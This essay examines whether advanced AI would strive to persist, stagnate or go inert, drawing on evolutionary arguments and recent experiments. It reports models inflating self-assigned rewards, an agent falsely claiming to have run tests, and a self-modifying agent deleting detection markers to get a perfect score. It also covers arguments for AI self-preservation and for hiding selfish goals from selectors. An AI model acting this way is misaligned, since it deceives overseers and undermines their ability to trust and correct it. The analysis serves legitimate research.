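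In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that human intelligence doesn't work this way. Someone who goes to get a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate the world's resources or make sure nobody can stop them.

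People care about many things besides coffee, which limits what they will do to get it. Mitchell's example is good evidence that an intelligent being need not pursue a small goal regardless of the consequences. It is weaker evidence about survival, because someone fetching coffee does step out of the way of a car. Either evolution or the goal itself could explain this, since the person has an inherited fear of injury and also can't deliver the coffee if injured.

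### Machines that have to maintain themselves

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist at the Basque research foundation Ikerbasque, told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body. He reasons from the cell, which needs matter and energy from outside to constantly rebuild itself but must also stay separate from its surroundings. It therefore regulates what passes through its membrane. Things in the world are good or bad for the cell depending on whether they help it continue.

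Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills weaken when it stops practising them, but which overheats if it practises too much. It has to manage its temperature and energy to keep the abilities it uses to manage them. If asked to do a job, such a robot might suggest waiting until tomorrow. In his view, the robot would put its own existence before other people's tasks, so self-preservation couldn't be a mere subgoal.

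This doesn't fit Menezes's division between designed and evolved systems. Engineers might build the robot without any evolutionary process, but it would still have to keep acting to stay intact and would soon stop working if it became inert.

A system can depend on its own activity without having a goal of continuing. A flame, for example, draws in the air that keeps it burning but doesn't try to stay alight. Di Paolo's hypothetical robot differs from a flame because it would sense its own condition and adjust what it does. Whether that amounts to caring about survival is a philosophical question.

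### What persists

Menezes says evolution preserves the species, not the individual, which weakens the link between evolution and a desire to stay alive. Boudry mentions two exceptions to self-preservation, the honeybee that dies when it stings and the male praying mantis that the female eats after mating. Each animal's death can still help spread its genes. The bee's death does this by protecting its relatives in the hive.

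The implications for a single AI that never copies itself depend on what is supposed to persist:

| What persists | What counts as success | What this means for a single AI that never copies itself |
|---|---|---|
| The organism | The same individual continues to exist | It succeeds by protecting itself |
| The lineage | The individual has descendants | It has no lineage, unless its own later versions count as descendants |
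| The type | At least one system of that kind exists | The type disappears with it, unless someone builds another |
| The goal | Some system continues to pursue it | It can accept being replaced by a system with the same goal |

Bostrom suggests that advanced programs might copy themselves, move between bodies and exchange memories and skills, so that nobody could say clearly where one individual ended and another began. He thinks it might then make more sense to identify them by their final values.

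It is unclear whether a lone AI could be subject to natural selection. Lewontin's three conditions describe a population that reproduces, so one AI without offspring can't meet them. On a broader view, differences in survival are enough for selection, even without reproduction.

Suppose a factory builds 1,000 machines that can't copy themselves. Half have a 10% chance of breaking down each year, and half have a 1% chance. After 20 years, about 61 of the fragile machines and 409 of the durable ones will still be working. Durable machines will then make up 87% of the working machines, up from 50%, although none has reproduced.

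Selection through survival changes the proportions of the two kinds of machine, but it doesn't make any machine more durable than it was at the start. Ordinary evolution doesn't have this limit, because reproduction copies the successful machines with small variations, some of which can be improvements. Without reproduction or some other source of new variants, selection can only use up the variety it began with.

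A lone AI has no other machines to outlast. If it were still running after a thousand years, an observer could infer that it was good at lasting, as a pyramid is, but its age would be no evidence that it had a goal of persisting. If it kept rewriting itself, its versions would vary and inherit traits from earlier ones, but each would replace the one before, so there would be no better version elsewhere to take over after a fatal mistake.

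Menezes's contrast therefore combines how a system originated with whether it faces selection now. An AI might evolve in a large population, acquire a strong drive to survive, and then become the only one left. It would still have the drive, but selection would no longer remove versions that lost it.

### Whether selection prevents inactivity

Persisting doesn't always require much activity. Some seeds and bacterial spores remain dormant for years and resume growth when conditions improve. Selection favours dormancy where it is the best way to survive. An evolved AI in a safe place with a reliable power supply might do very little for a long time, even if its only goal was to persist.

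Evolution also doesn't prevent animals from short-circuiting their drives. Natural selection produced the rats in James Olds's experiments, yet they pressed a lever about every two seconds to stimulate their brains. Omohundro compares such a rat to an alcoholic taking a drink. The rats' drives had led their ancestors to food and mates, but those ancestors had never encountered electrical brain stimulation, so selection could not have favoured rats that resisted it.

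This creates a problem for Menezes. He describes human drives such as hunger and boredom as "fuzzy heuristics", and an evolved superintelligence would presumably also have drives that only approximate the goal of persisting. By his premises, it could overcome any barrier to changing those drives, and it could make itself permanently full, comfortable and entertained. If a designed machine rewrites itself to get a higher score, we should expect an evolved one to do the same.

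Menezes can answer that individuals that do this will die out. Suppose that 90% of a population is vulnerable to some form of self-stimulation and 10% is resistant, that offspring take after their parents, and that vulnerable individuals have half as many offspring as resistant ones. After ten generations, more than 99% of the population will be resistant.

But that answer requires a population in which some individuals are already resistant and pass their resistance on, and which lasts long enough for them to take over. Selection left fewer vulnerable individuals in later generations, but it didn't stop any of the vulnerable ones from short-circuiting themselves. Menezes assumes that evolved superintelligences remain inside an evolutionary process, where resistance could spread this way. But an evolved superintelligence that had outlived all its rivals would be in much the same position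 as a designed one.

Selection doesn't necessarily favour complexity either. Tapeworms absorb food from their hosts and have no gut. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues observed a similar loss when they copied a virus's genetic material, RNA, in test tubes. The RNA no longer had to infect cells, only to be copied quickly, and it became much shorter over many rounds of copying.

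A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that a full-length molecule doubles once an hour and a shortened one doubles twice an hour. If the population starts with one short molecule for every million long ones, the two kinds will be about equally common after 20 hours, and an hour later there will be about twice as many short ones as long ones. In Menezes's sense, the short molecules are better at persisting because they have lost most of what the virus could do.

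### Intelligence as a temporary adaptation

Karl Schroeder's science-fiction novel *Permanence* (2002) applies this idea to intelligence. In an essay on the novel, also titled *Permanence*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković treats the idea as a possible answer to Fermi's paradox, the question of why people have found no sign of alien civilisations. Earth is about 4.6 billion years old, and the average Earth-like planet in the galaxy is about 6.4 billion, so many civilisations should have had a head start of more than a billion years.

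In the novel, intelligence is a trait like any other, and species keep it only while it gives them an advantage. One character compares humans with crocodiles. People could use technology to settle in a swamp, but over thousands or millions of years some war, revolt or breakdown would interrupt the technology. The crocodiles would then take over again, because they only have to swim and eat.

In the novel's second argument, Schroeder's character says that people once had to think hard about throwing a spear and can now do it without thinking. The character expects the same to happen with physics and engineering. A species that had fully mastered them would maintain its machines by instinct and have no further use for conscious thought. It might go on travelling between the stars this way for millions of years.

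Ćirković describes the result as a cycle. A species first survives through its body and instincts, then through technology, and finally through body and instincts again as its scattered settlements adapt to their own surroundings. One ancient civilisation in the novel foresees this and tries to prevent it, but fitter descendants that need no tools or culture eventually replace it on all its worlds. Faster evolution doesn't help, since it also brings the decline sooner.

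Menezes concludes that, in the long run, intelligence is possible only inside evolutionary processes. If Schroeder is right, almost the reverse is true. In *Permanence*, evolution continues and removes intelligence, because organisms can persist without it.

Ćirković doesn't endorse the hypothesis and identifies several weaknesses in it. One is that it relies on adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits of most organisms. Biologists have disputed this view since the nineteenth century. He thinks its biggest problem may be that it explains little about mass extinctions, in which survival may depend more on luck than on being well adapted.

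He also points out that an advanced civilisation might protect itself deliberately. He imagines "concentric rings" of safety mechanisms, each of which starts working when the previous ones have failed. Suppose there are five rings, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in any given century. If the failures are independent, all five will fail together in one century out of 100,000, or about a hundred times in a billion years. With ten rings, the chance of a total failure in a billion years falls to about 1 in 1,000. The rings might not be independent, however, because a civil war could disable most of them at once.

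No observed species has gone through the whole cycle, so the hypothesis remains speculation about what selection could do over very long periods. Tapeworms and viral RNA make it more plausible that selection can remove a burdensome ability that has stopped being useful. They don't show that intelligence will stop being useful, especially if the environment keeps changing or other intelligent beings compete for the same resources.

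Ćirković also mentions an idea that doesn't depend on selection: if the universe contains a finite amount of information, an intelligence could eventually process all of it and would then have nothing left to do. The idea appears in a 1987 short story by Vladimir Khlumov and a later paper by the astrophysicist Vladimir Lipunov. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, an immensely old civilisation stops because it has seen everything it wanted to see. This could happen to a designed or an evolved mind, but only if it was active mainly in order to learn; a paperclip maximizer that understood the whole universe would still have a reason to make paperclips.

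## Whether any AI could be free of selection, and whether it would stagnate

Menezes's prediction concerns a designed machine that no evolutionary process acts on. Real AI systems don't fit this description well, because people constantly decide which ones to keep. Developers repair or abandon systems that stop working, and copy those that work well onto thousands of computers. Lenat, for example, repaired Eurisko when it kept going idle overnight.

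If decisions like these count as selection, that selection makes inertness less likely. Suppose a developer builds 100 designs and 10 go idle within a month. The developer will base the next 100 on the 90 that kept working, so fewer of the new designs are likely to go idle.

But developers can only select against what they observe. If a design has a 1% chance per century of becoming inert, a one-year trial of one copy has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing the problem. A developer who ran 1,000 copies for a year would still have about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. Trials would be even less useful against the failure Menezes describes. His machine becomes inert only once it is intelligent enough to break the lock on its goal, so less capable versions could pass any number of trials without revealing the problem.

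### Competition between developers

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, and that this will favour selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his argument before replying to it. Its main steps are:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later systems keep features of earlier ones, and some systems spread more than others. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection are therefore met.
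2. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves only in particular circumstances, such as when it helps relatives or when others are likely to return the favour.
3. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold for machines that surpass people in every kind of thinking.
4. Companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI agents in order to beat their rivals, and will hand over more and more decisions to them.
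5. The AI agents that spread will therefore tend to deceive people, seek power and protect themselves.

Selection could favour persistence without anyone intending it. Suppose companies install 1,000 copies each of two equally useful systems. One is easy to remove, and companies drop 20% of its remaining copies each year. The other is so closely tied into payroll and ordering that they drop only 5%. After ten years, about 107 copies of the first and 599 of the second remain, so the system that is harder to remove makes up 85% of the total.

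If Hendrycks is right, nearly all designed machines would tend to persist by the time anyone built a superintelligence, so Menezes's prediction would apply to very few of them.

### Selection as domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on luck.

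AI development differs from typical biological evolution in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, so a new system may inherit features from many unrelated ones. Engineers can also redesign a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds through small changes. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people choose which systems to continue and can do so with a purpose in mind.

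They compare this to animal domestication. Many dog breeds are meek and obedient because breeders wanted those traits and killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold here too, but the result is almost the opposite of selfishness. In their view, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include dog breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing.

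Boudry and Friederich call an AI system "domesticated" if people control its reproduction by deciding which systems to develop, copy and release. They give the example of GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself and competing with other language models. A domesticated system is not necessarily safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

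A machine that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish goals. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a machine would have to be selfish already, so its deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. They add that in a properly Darwinian explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and successfully selecting against it. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's account of where selfishness comes from. But it doesn't rule out a machine that protects itself as a means to some other goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does, and Boudry and Friederich don't address that argument.

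They also dispute the idea that commercial competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines and aircraft makers competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators required it, and companies could lose business or face lawsuits after a disaster. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures and led to expensive settlements that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over time.

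Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two reasons AI may be harder to regulate than a reactor. It has far more uses, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its designers don't fully understand how it works. They answer the second point by noting that breeders selected plants and animals successfully for centuries without knowing about DNA, although some potato varieties turned out to be poisonous.

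The comparison with flying is weakest where failures are hard to see. A customer may not know that an AI system has concealed a mistake, whereas everyone knows when a plane has crashed. Customers would then select for systems that appear reliable. In the payroll example, people make every decision to keep or remove a system, yet none of them wanted the result. Domestication therefore lets people select against selfishness only if they notice the trait and act on it.

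On both accounts, people would discard systems that stop doing useful work. On Boudry and Friederich's account, a population of designed machines could stay active because its owners want the work done, even if no machine had a goal of persisting. Menezes divides machines into evolved ones that want to persist and designed ones that become inert, which leaves out this possibility.

Domestication would end if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". They agree with Hendrycks that the results could be very dangerous if the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations. But they doubt that a superintelligence would submit to blind selection, because it could choose its own improvements, as engineers do now, and would have much more control over its evolution than people have had over theirs.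 They expect natural selection to become less important as intelligence increases. They call this speculative, but if they are right, a very advanced AI could come close to meeting Menezes's condition by taking control of its own development.

### How rivals might change an AI's goal

Selection changes which AIs remain, but an AI might also change its own goal in response to rivals. Miller and colleagues described how an agent could alter its utility function to make its promises believable, and they considered how far such changes would go in three environments. The last column of the table applies their answers to Menezes's question.

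| Environment | What happens to the AI's goal | What this means for inertness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is by far the most powerful agent | It keeps its original goal | Rivals put no pressure on it to stay active |
| A few other agents are powerful enough to matter | It changes its goal somewhat so that they treat it better | A constant utility function would make its promises worthless |
| Many similar AIs compete on the edge of survival | It gives almost all the weight in its utility function to influencing others and surviving | An AI that stopped acting would soon be destroyed |

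They call the last environment "hyper-competitive" and define it by four conditions: many AIs compete for limited resources they need to survive, an AI dies if it is slightly less competitive than its neighbours, all the AIs have the same technology, and they don't agree to limit the competition.

Suppose each AI gives a fraction p of its utility function to goals that make others cooperate with it, and the rest to its original goal. It earns 100 + 10p units of resources a day and dies if its daily earnings fall more than 1 unit behind the leader's. If the leader has p = 0.5, the others need at least 0.4. But any AI can gain by raising p a little, which raises the minimum for everyone else. This continues until the leader reaches p = 1 and the others need at least 0.9. A paperclip maximizer could then survive only if it gave paperclips at most 10% of the weight in its utility function.

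One of the three authors teaches a grimmer version to his game theory students. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys its remaining food and promises to free 70% of the people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves most. Each person has a reason to go slightly further than the others, until the winners are barely better off than if they had died.

The citizens could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, and AIs could also agree to keep p low. But an AI might secretly break the agreement in a way only one neighbour could observe, and gain that neighbour's cooperation. Competition might not lead every AI to the same goal, either. If aggressive AIs do well against passive ones but badly against each other, a mixture of the two could last.

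Miller and colleagues think a former paperclip maximizer would probably always value paperclips to some extent, because when it first changed its goal, it would probably have added a rule against any later change that reduced the expected number of paperclips. They show what could happen without this rule. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to value both products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they can make in peacetime outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips, although each change to its goal looked worthwhile at the time.

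Competition can therefore destroy an AI's original goal, but the goal that replaced it would still keep the AI active. Even the most powerful AI might face some of this pressure. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI which dominated the solar system might expect to eventually meet equally powerful agents from elsewhere in the universe. It would then have a reason to prepare for rivals before it had any.

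### A single AI made of many parts

A singleton that no longer depends on people comes closest to Menezes's condition. It would have no competitors and nobody to switch it off. Some people argue that even this AI could not be free of evolution, because it would still contain a population of parts.

A self-sufficient AI would need computers, power stations, mines and factories. These wear out, so the AI would have to keep replacing them. Its parts would differ slightly in their hardware and stored software. If a difference helped a part last longer or led the AI to make more parts like it, that difference would spread. A central controller would have to find and remove harmful differences, but it could not predict all the effects of so many parts on a complicated world.

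This argument is right that having only one AI doesn't rule out selection, but selection also requires the differences to pass to later parts. If a factory builds every replacement from the same checked blueprint, a useful accident in one machine disappears when that machine wears out. Computers are already good at checking such blueprints, commonly by calculating a 256-bit code from a file and comparing it with the code for the original. If the file has changed at random, the chance that the codes still match is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

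The check is less useful when the AI changes its software deliberately. An AI that learns has to update what it stores, and a matching code shows only that two files are the same, not whether an update was a good idea. Methods and habits that one part learns could spread to other parts because they work, or because something else about them gets them copied. The argument is stronger for an AI that learns continuously in many places than for one that rarely changes. Nobody has calculated how fast this selection would act or whether it could overcome an AI's efforts to control it.

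Selection among parts also wouldn't necessarily keep the whole AI active. Cancer cells multiply faster than their neighbours and can kill the body they depend on. Similarly, a program that took over more and more of the AI's computers could leave the AI unable to do anything else.

### Becoming inert by accident

Suppose, however, that a singleton has no selection among its parts. If it scores the future realistically, it won't deliberately give itself a constant utility function, but it might still acquire one by accident. This suggests a stronger version of Menezes's claim, a reconstruction that he doesn't offer himself:

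1. In every century, there is some chance that a damaged file, a bad update or a mistaken judgment makes the AI inert.
2. An inert AI does nothing to repair itself, and a singleton has no makers or rivals able to restart it.
3. The AI therefore can't leave this state once it has entered it.
4. Over a long enough time, it will almost certainly enter it.

If an AI has a 1% chance of becoming inactive each century, the chance that it is still active after 1,000 centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Reducing the risk to 0.001% per century raises this to about 99%, but after 100,000 centuries it would still fall to about 37%.

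This version applies even if the AI doesn't score the future hedonistically or prefer a satisfied goal, but only if the risk stays above some minimum. If the AI halved its risk every century, from 1% to 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, it would have about a 98% chance of never becoming inert, however long it lasted. An AI that cared about its goal would have good reason to keep reducing the risk, though physical limits might prevent it from halving it forever.

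The 1% figure is also only an illustration, and most accidental changes probably wouldn't produce a goal that is always satisfied. Suppose an accident changes the AI's goal with a probability of 1% per century, and one change in 1,000 makes it inert. After 1,000 centuries, the AI's goal would have changed about ten times, but the AI would still have a 99% chance of being active. So accidental drift is more likely to replace the AI's original goal than to make the AI inert.

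### Copies that correct or restart each other

The AI could protect its goal by storing several copies, comparing them, and correcting any copy that disagreed with the majority. In *weak point in most important century lock in*, an essay on how far a society could lock in its future, Holden Karnofsky suggests that digital societies could remain stable for billions of years in a similar way, by keeping multiple copies of anything important and using them to reverse unwanted changes.

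The table assumes that each copy has a 1% chance per century of becoming corrupted, that the copies fail independently, and that the goal is lost only if most of them fail between two comparisons.

| Arrangement | Chance that the goal survives 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.00004 |
| Three copies, compared once a century | 0.74 |
| Five copies, compared once a century | 0.99 |
| Three copies, compared once a year | 0.997 |

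Frequent checks help because they give a second copy less time to fail before the AI repairs the first. With three copies, two would have to fail in the same year.

These figures depend heavily on the copies failing independently. If there is also a 0.01% chance per century of a fault that affects every copy at once, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries can't exceed about 90%, however many copies the AI keeps. A mistake in the program that compares the copies could be such a fault.

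Error correction preserves the stored text of a goal, but the AI also has to interpret that text. A goal of making people happy could remain stored unchanged while the AI's idea of happiness, or of what counts as a person, gradually shifted. Error correction also can't stop the process Menezes describes. If the AI would choose to rewrite its goal after thinking about it for long enough, every copy would probably make the same choice.

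Another safeguard is to run several copies of the whole AI and let the active ones restart any that become inert. This works as long as at least one copy stays active. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of stopping in any century, the chance that two copies both stop in the same century is 1 in 10,000. The pair has about a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, and three copies have about a 99.9% chance.

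Restarting invalidates the third step of the reconstruction, because it lets the AI leave the inert state. But it can also bring selection back. Suppose an AI runs a large number of copies, half with a 1% chance of stopping per century and half with a 0.1% chance. When a copy stops, a randomly chosen active copy replaces it with a duplicate of itself. After 100 centuries, the more reliable kind will make up about 71% of the copies, and after 1,000 centuries more than 99.9%. This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions.

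The AI could prevent this by restarting every copy from one protected original. Each restart would erase any differences that had arisen, so they couldn't accumulate. The AI would still have to protect the original, perhaps by storing several copies of it and comparing them.

This makes it hard for an AI to be completely free of selection and also become inert by accident. An AI that corrects its errors well is unlikely to become inert this way, and if it corrects them badly but has many copies that can replace one another, selection will favour the copies that stay active. The reconstruction works best for an AI with a single copy, or with copies that all fail together. An advanced AI that cared about its goal would have good reason to avoid both situations.

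### Whether progress needs rivals

An AI could remain active for a very long time and still stagnate. The main theoretical argument for stagnation is that competition forces systems to improve, so a singleton would gradually stop improving.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson looks at human institutions and other complex systems for evidence of why some keep growing and innovating while others "rot". Earth's biosphere has slowly accumulated innovations, although individual organisms decay and die. Industries supplied by many different firms tend to keep innovating, but innovation falls sharply when only a few firms dominate. Older firms grow more slowly than younger ones, although they don't seem more likely to die in any given year. Empires rise and fall, and new research that Hanson cited in a December 2023 addition found that ancient states became more fragile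 as they aged.

Hanson leaves open whether a world government would behave like a competitive industry or an ageing firm. In another post, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he suggests that weak government may have helped cultures adapt in the past by allowing more competition. A stronger government could keep a society running with less competition, which might allow its culture to become dysfunctional. But he adds that a capable government could reverse the decline if it aimed at adaptive goals.

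Econlib's *AI vs the Rent Seekers* describes the economist Mancur Olson's related theory that the longer a society stays stable, the more interest groups win protection from competition. These groups use the government to get a larger share of existing wealth, and the economy stagnates. Olson thought that historically only a massive shock, such as a devastating war, had broken their hold.

These examples suggest at least three different causes of stagnation. The one Olson describes depends on groups with conflicting interests. A singleton with one goal might have no such groups, though it could develop them if its parts had goals of their own. The evidence from industries concerns competition more directly, but it doesn't show that more rivals always bring more progress. The studies Hanson cites examine the "inverted U", the hypothesis that innovation is greatest at an intermediate level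 of competition.

A third cause, in software, could affect a singleton whatever its goal. Hanson explains that programmers add features and adapt a large program to new hardware in haphazard ways, so once-separate parts come to depend on each other and each further change becomes harder. A program with 10 parts has 45 pairs that could interfere with each other, and one with 100 parts has 4,950. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but people almost always replace large programs eventually.

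Software also rots at companies with many competitors, so a lack of rivals isn't the cause. But rivals make it easier to recover, since a newer company can start again with a simpler program. A singleton would have to replace its own software while using it. It might do this by building and testing a successor before switching over, or by keeping its parts as separate as possible. Hanson asks whether simple, modular systems would be enough to prevent rot in a world government, and the same question applies to a singleton AI.

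A singleton could also have a reason to improve even without rivals. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can either make 1,000 paperclips or use the same resources for research that lets it make ten more paperclips a day. After 100 days, the research will have made up for the 1,000 paperclips. If the machine expects to run for longer than that, its goal gives it a reason to do the research. A machine with a constant utility function has no such reason, because it values every outcome equally.

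Even the paperclip maximizer would eventually stop improving itself if each advance were harder than the last. Suppose each improvement uses twice the resources of the previous one and adds half as many paperclips a day. If the first takes 100 days to make up for the paperclips those resources could have made, the next four take 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600 days. A machine that expects to run for 10,000 days will make four improvements and stop. One that expects to run for a million days will make only seven. Both will keep making paperclips at a steady rate, so they stagnate without becoming inert.

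Competitors would change this calculation if falling behind meant destruction. The machine might then make an improvement that would yield fewer paperclips than the same resources could produce directly. Rivals also try different methods, and their successes can reveal mistakes that a single planner has missed. A singleton could get some of this benefit by running several research programmes and giving resources to those that produced the best results. Selection would then act on its ideas but not on its goal. But the same planner would judge all the results, so a mistake in its standards could mislead every programme.

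### Stopping progress on purpose

An AI or a government might also choose to stagnate. Karnofsky expects technological improvement to slow eventually, because there will be less left to improve, while advanced technology would give people much more control over the world. He thinks this makes it more likely that some government will decide to keep things as they are.

The error correction that protects a goal could also enforce this decision. If the system reverses every change, it will remove new discoveries along with damage. It could stay active for millions of years, running its power stations and defending itself, and succeed by its own standards without learning anything.

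Keeping the goal fixed while letting everything else change would avoid this kind of stagnation. That would be relatively easy if the AI kept its goal in a separate file. It would be much harder if the goal depended on the same neural network weights as the AI's knowledge. In that case, learning something new could also change the goal, and the safest way to preserve the goal might be to stop the AI from learning.

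## What existing AI systems show

No existing AI system is free from selection, and developers have probably discarded versions that tended to do nothing. Language models learn from human writing, so they may copy habits that evolution gave to people. They also have no explicit utility function that they could replace with a constant. Experiments on existing systems can test only parts of the argument, such as whether a system that controls its own score will inflate it.

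### Systems that can influence their own score

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, control over their own reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in one sentence. In each of 500 training rounds, the model received a reward, and the training program made highly rewarded outputs more likely.

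In the control version, the reward was the accuracy of the answer. In a second version, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect the reward. In a third, the grade was the reward.

When Llama's reward for writing summaries was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while accuracy, measured by overlap in wording with a reference summary, stayed at about 0.05. In the control version, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and by 0.55 when inflating the grade earned nothing, so ordinary overconfidence may account for more of the gap than control over the reward does. The inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, for film reviews, where right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart.

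The paper also proves that a reward-maximising agent, like the chess agent that could fake its reward, should cheat if cheating always earns a reward of 1 and honest work always earns less. But the experiment doesn't show that the models were pursuing reward, because training would have made high grades more common either way.

The models had no opportunity to stop working, because the program required an answer and a grade in every round. Their learning came closer to stopping, which is stagnation without inertness. The program compares each reward with a running average of recent rewards and adjusts the model according to the difference. When the average is 0.5, a reward of 0.95 produces a strong adjustment. Once the average is also 0.95, the same reward produces no adjustment, whether the summary was good or bad.

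Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. The paper suggests that a capable model may treat cheating and doing the task as two sources of reward. However, only the grade affected the reward in this version. Mistral may simply have known single-digit arithmetic already and kept that ability because nothing in the training removed it.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a program that comes closer to Menezes's self-modifying machine. It uses a language model to write software, including its own code. The researchers kept an archive of versions, picked some as parents, had each parent write a modified version of itself, and tested the result.

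In one experiment, researchers wanted to stop a language model from pretending to use software tools. The model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and the test had passed, when it had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code put special markers around its record of every real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool use that hadn't happened.

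One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually reducing the problem. Another scored the full 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing because the model's imitations no longer contained the markers. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating happened more often when they didn't hide it.

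The agent got its perfect score by editing itself, as in Menezes's sliding-blocks puzzle. Deleting the markers changed what the evaluator could detect but not the evaluator's standard, and nothing shows that the agent deleted them in order to cheat. In the main experiments, only agents with imperfect scores could become parents. Zhang and colleagues say they kept most settings the same for the tool experiment. If this rule was among them, the agent could have no descendants, and selection worked against agents whose scores could not improve.

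The agents in a much larger case, OpenAI's July security incident, were also highly active. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that they seemed driven mainly by interest in how a test scored them.

### Agents without a task

Giving an agent no assignment tests more directly whether AI systems fall idle. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told six leading models of that year that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model worked in cycles and ended each cycle with a private note that it received at the start of the next. It could store memories and message a human operator, but it couldn't act on anything else. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles a run.

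The models stayed active in all 18 runs, writing an average of about 45,000 to 83,000 characters per run. In seven runs they set themselves projects, in four they ran experiments on their own thinking, and in seven they developed philosophical ideas about their own nature. In one run, OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find routes by following scent trails, designed an algorithm that added a second, repelling scent, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the steps in text and found four bugs.

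The kind of activity depended heavily on the model. GPT-5 and o3 produced projects in every run, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in every run. Szeider thinks these tendencies probably come from the models' training.

This is weak evidence that an AI without a goal would remain active. The prompt described each model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that had to choose what to explore, which is close to giving it a task. The program also started a new cycle whenever the last one ended. A model could still have written an empty note in all ten cycles, but none did. A stronger test would leave exploration out of the prompt, let the model end the run, and allow many more than ten cycles.

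Anthropic's May 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models describes conversations between two copies of the same model. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), the copies received only a minimal, open-ended instruction to interact, and their conversations tended towards what Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss attractor". An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards and then stay in.

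*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models from several companies. The researchers divided conversations into six phases, ending with "spiritual/meditative convergence" and "symbolic compression". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Other conversations never reached them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the sorting, including for its own conversations, so a second judge would make the finding more convincing.

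*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) scores each message for admiration. Gemini Flash Lite's average score rose from 0.059 early in the conversation to 0.213 late in it, and Qwen 3.5's rose from 0.026 to 0.136. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o mini also became more admiring, while Grok 4.1 and Nemotron became slightly less so.

These conversations look more like stagnation than inertness, because the models keep exchanging messages but settle into one kind. Each reply builds on the previous one, so a slight tendency to agree or praise can grow over many turns, even if neither model has satisfied a goal. It is unclear whether more capable models would avoid this. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* reports separate experiments in which a single model repeatedly attended to its own processing, and the effects were stronger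 in the newer and larger models of each family.

An agent with a task might also stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. In one set of trials, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It first had to pursue profit until the fund met a target, and then return to reducing emissions.

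The researchers measured two ways of failing to return. An agent drifted through action if it put too little of its new money into low-emission companies. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in them in an ordinary run but only 60% after the profit phase scored 0.2. An agent drifted through inaction if it failed to sell the high-emission shares it had bought earlier.

Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost only the right shares but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the profit phase got longer. "Inaction" here means that a busy agent neglected part of its job, so the result isn't evidence that agents become inert.

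The models differed widely. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in 240 runs, some of which had 64 such rounds.

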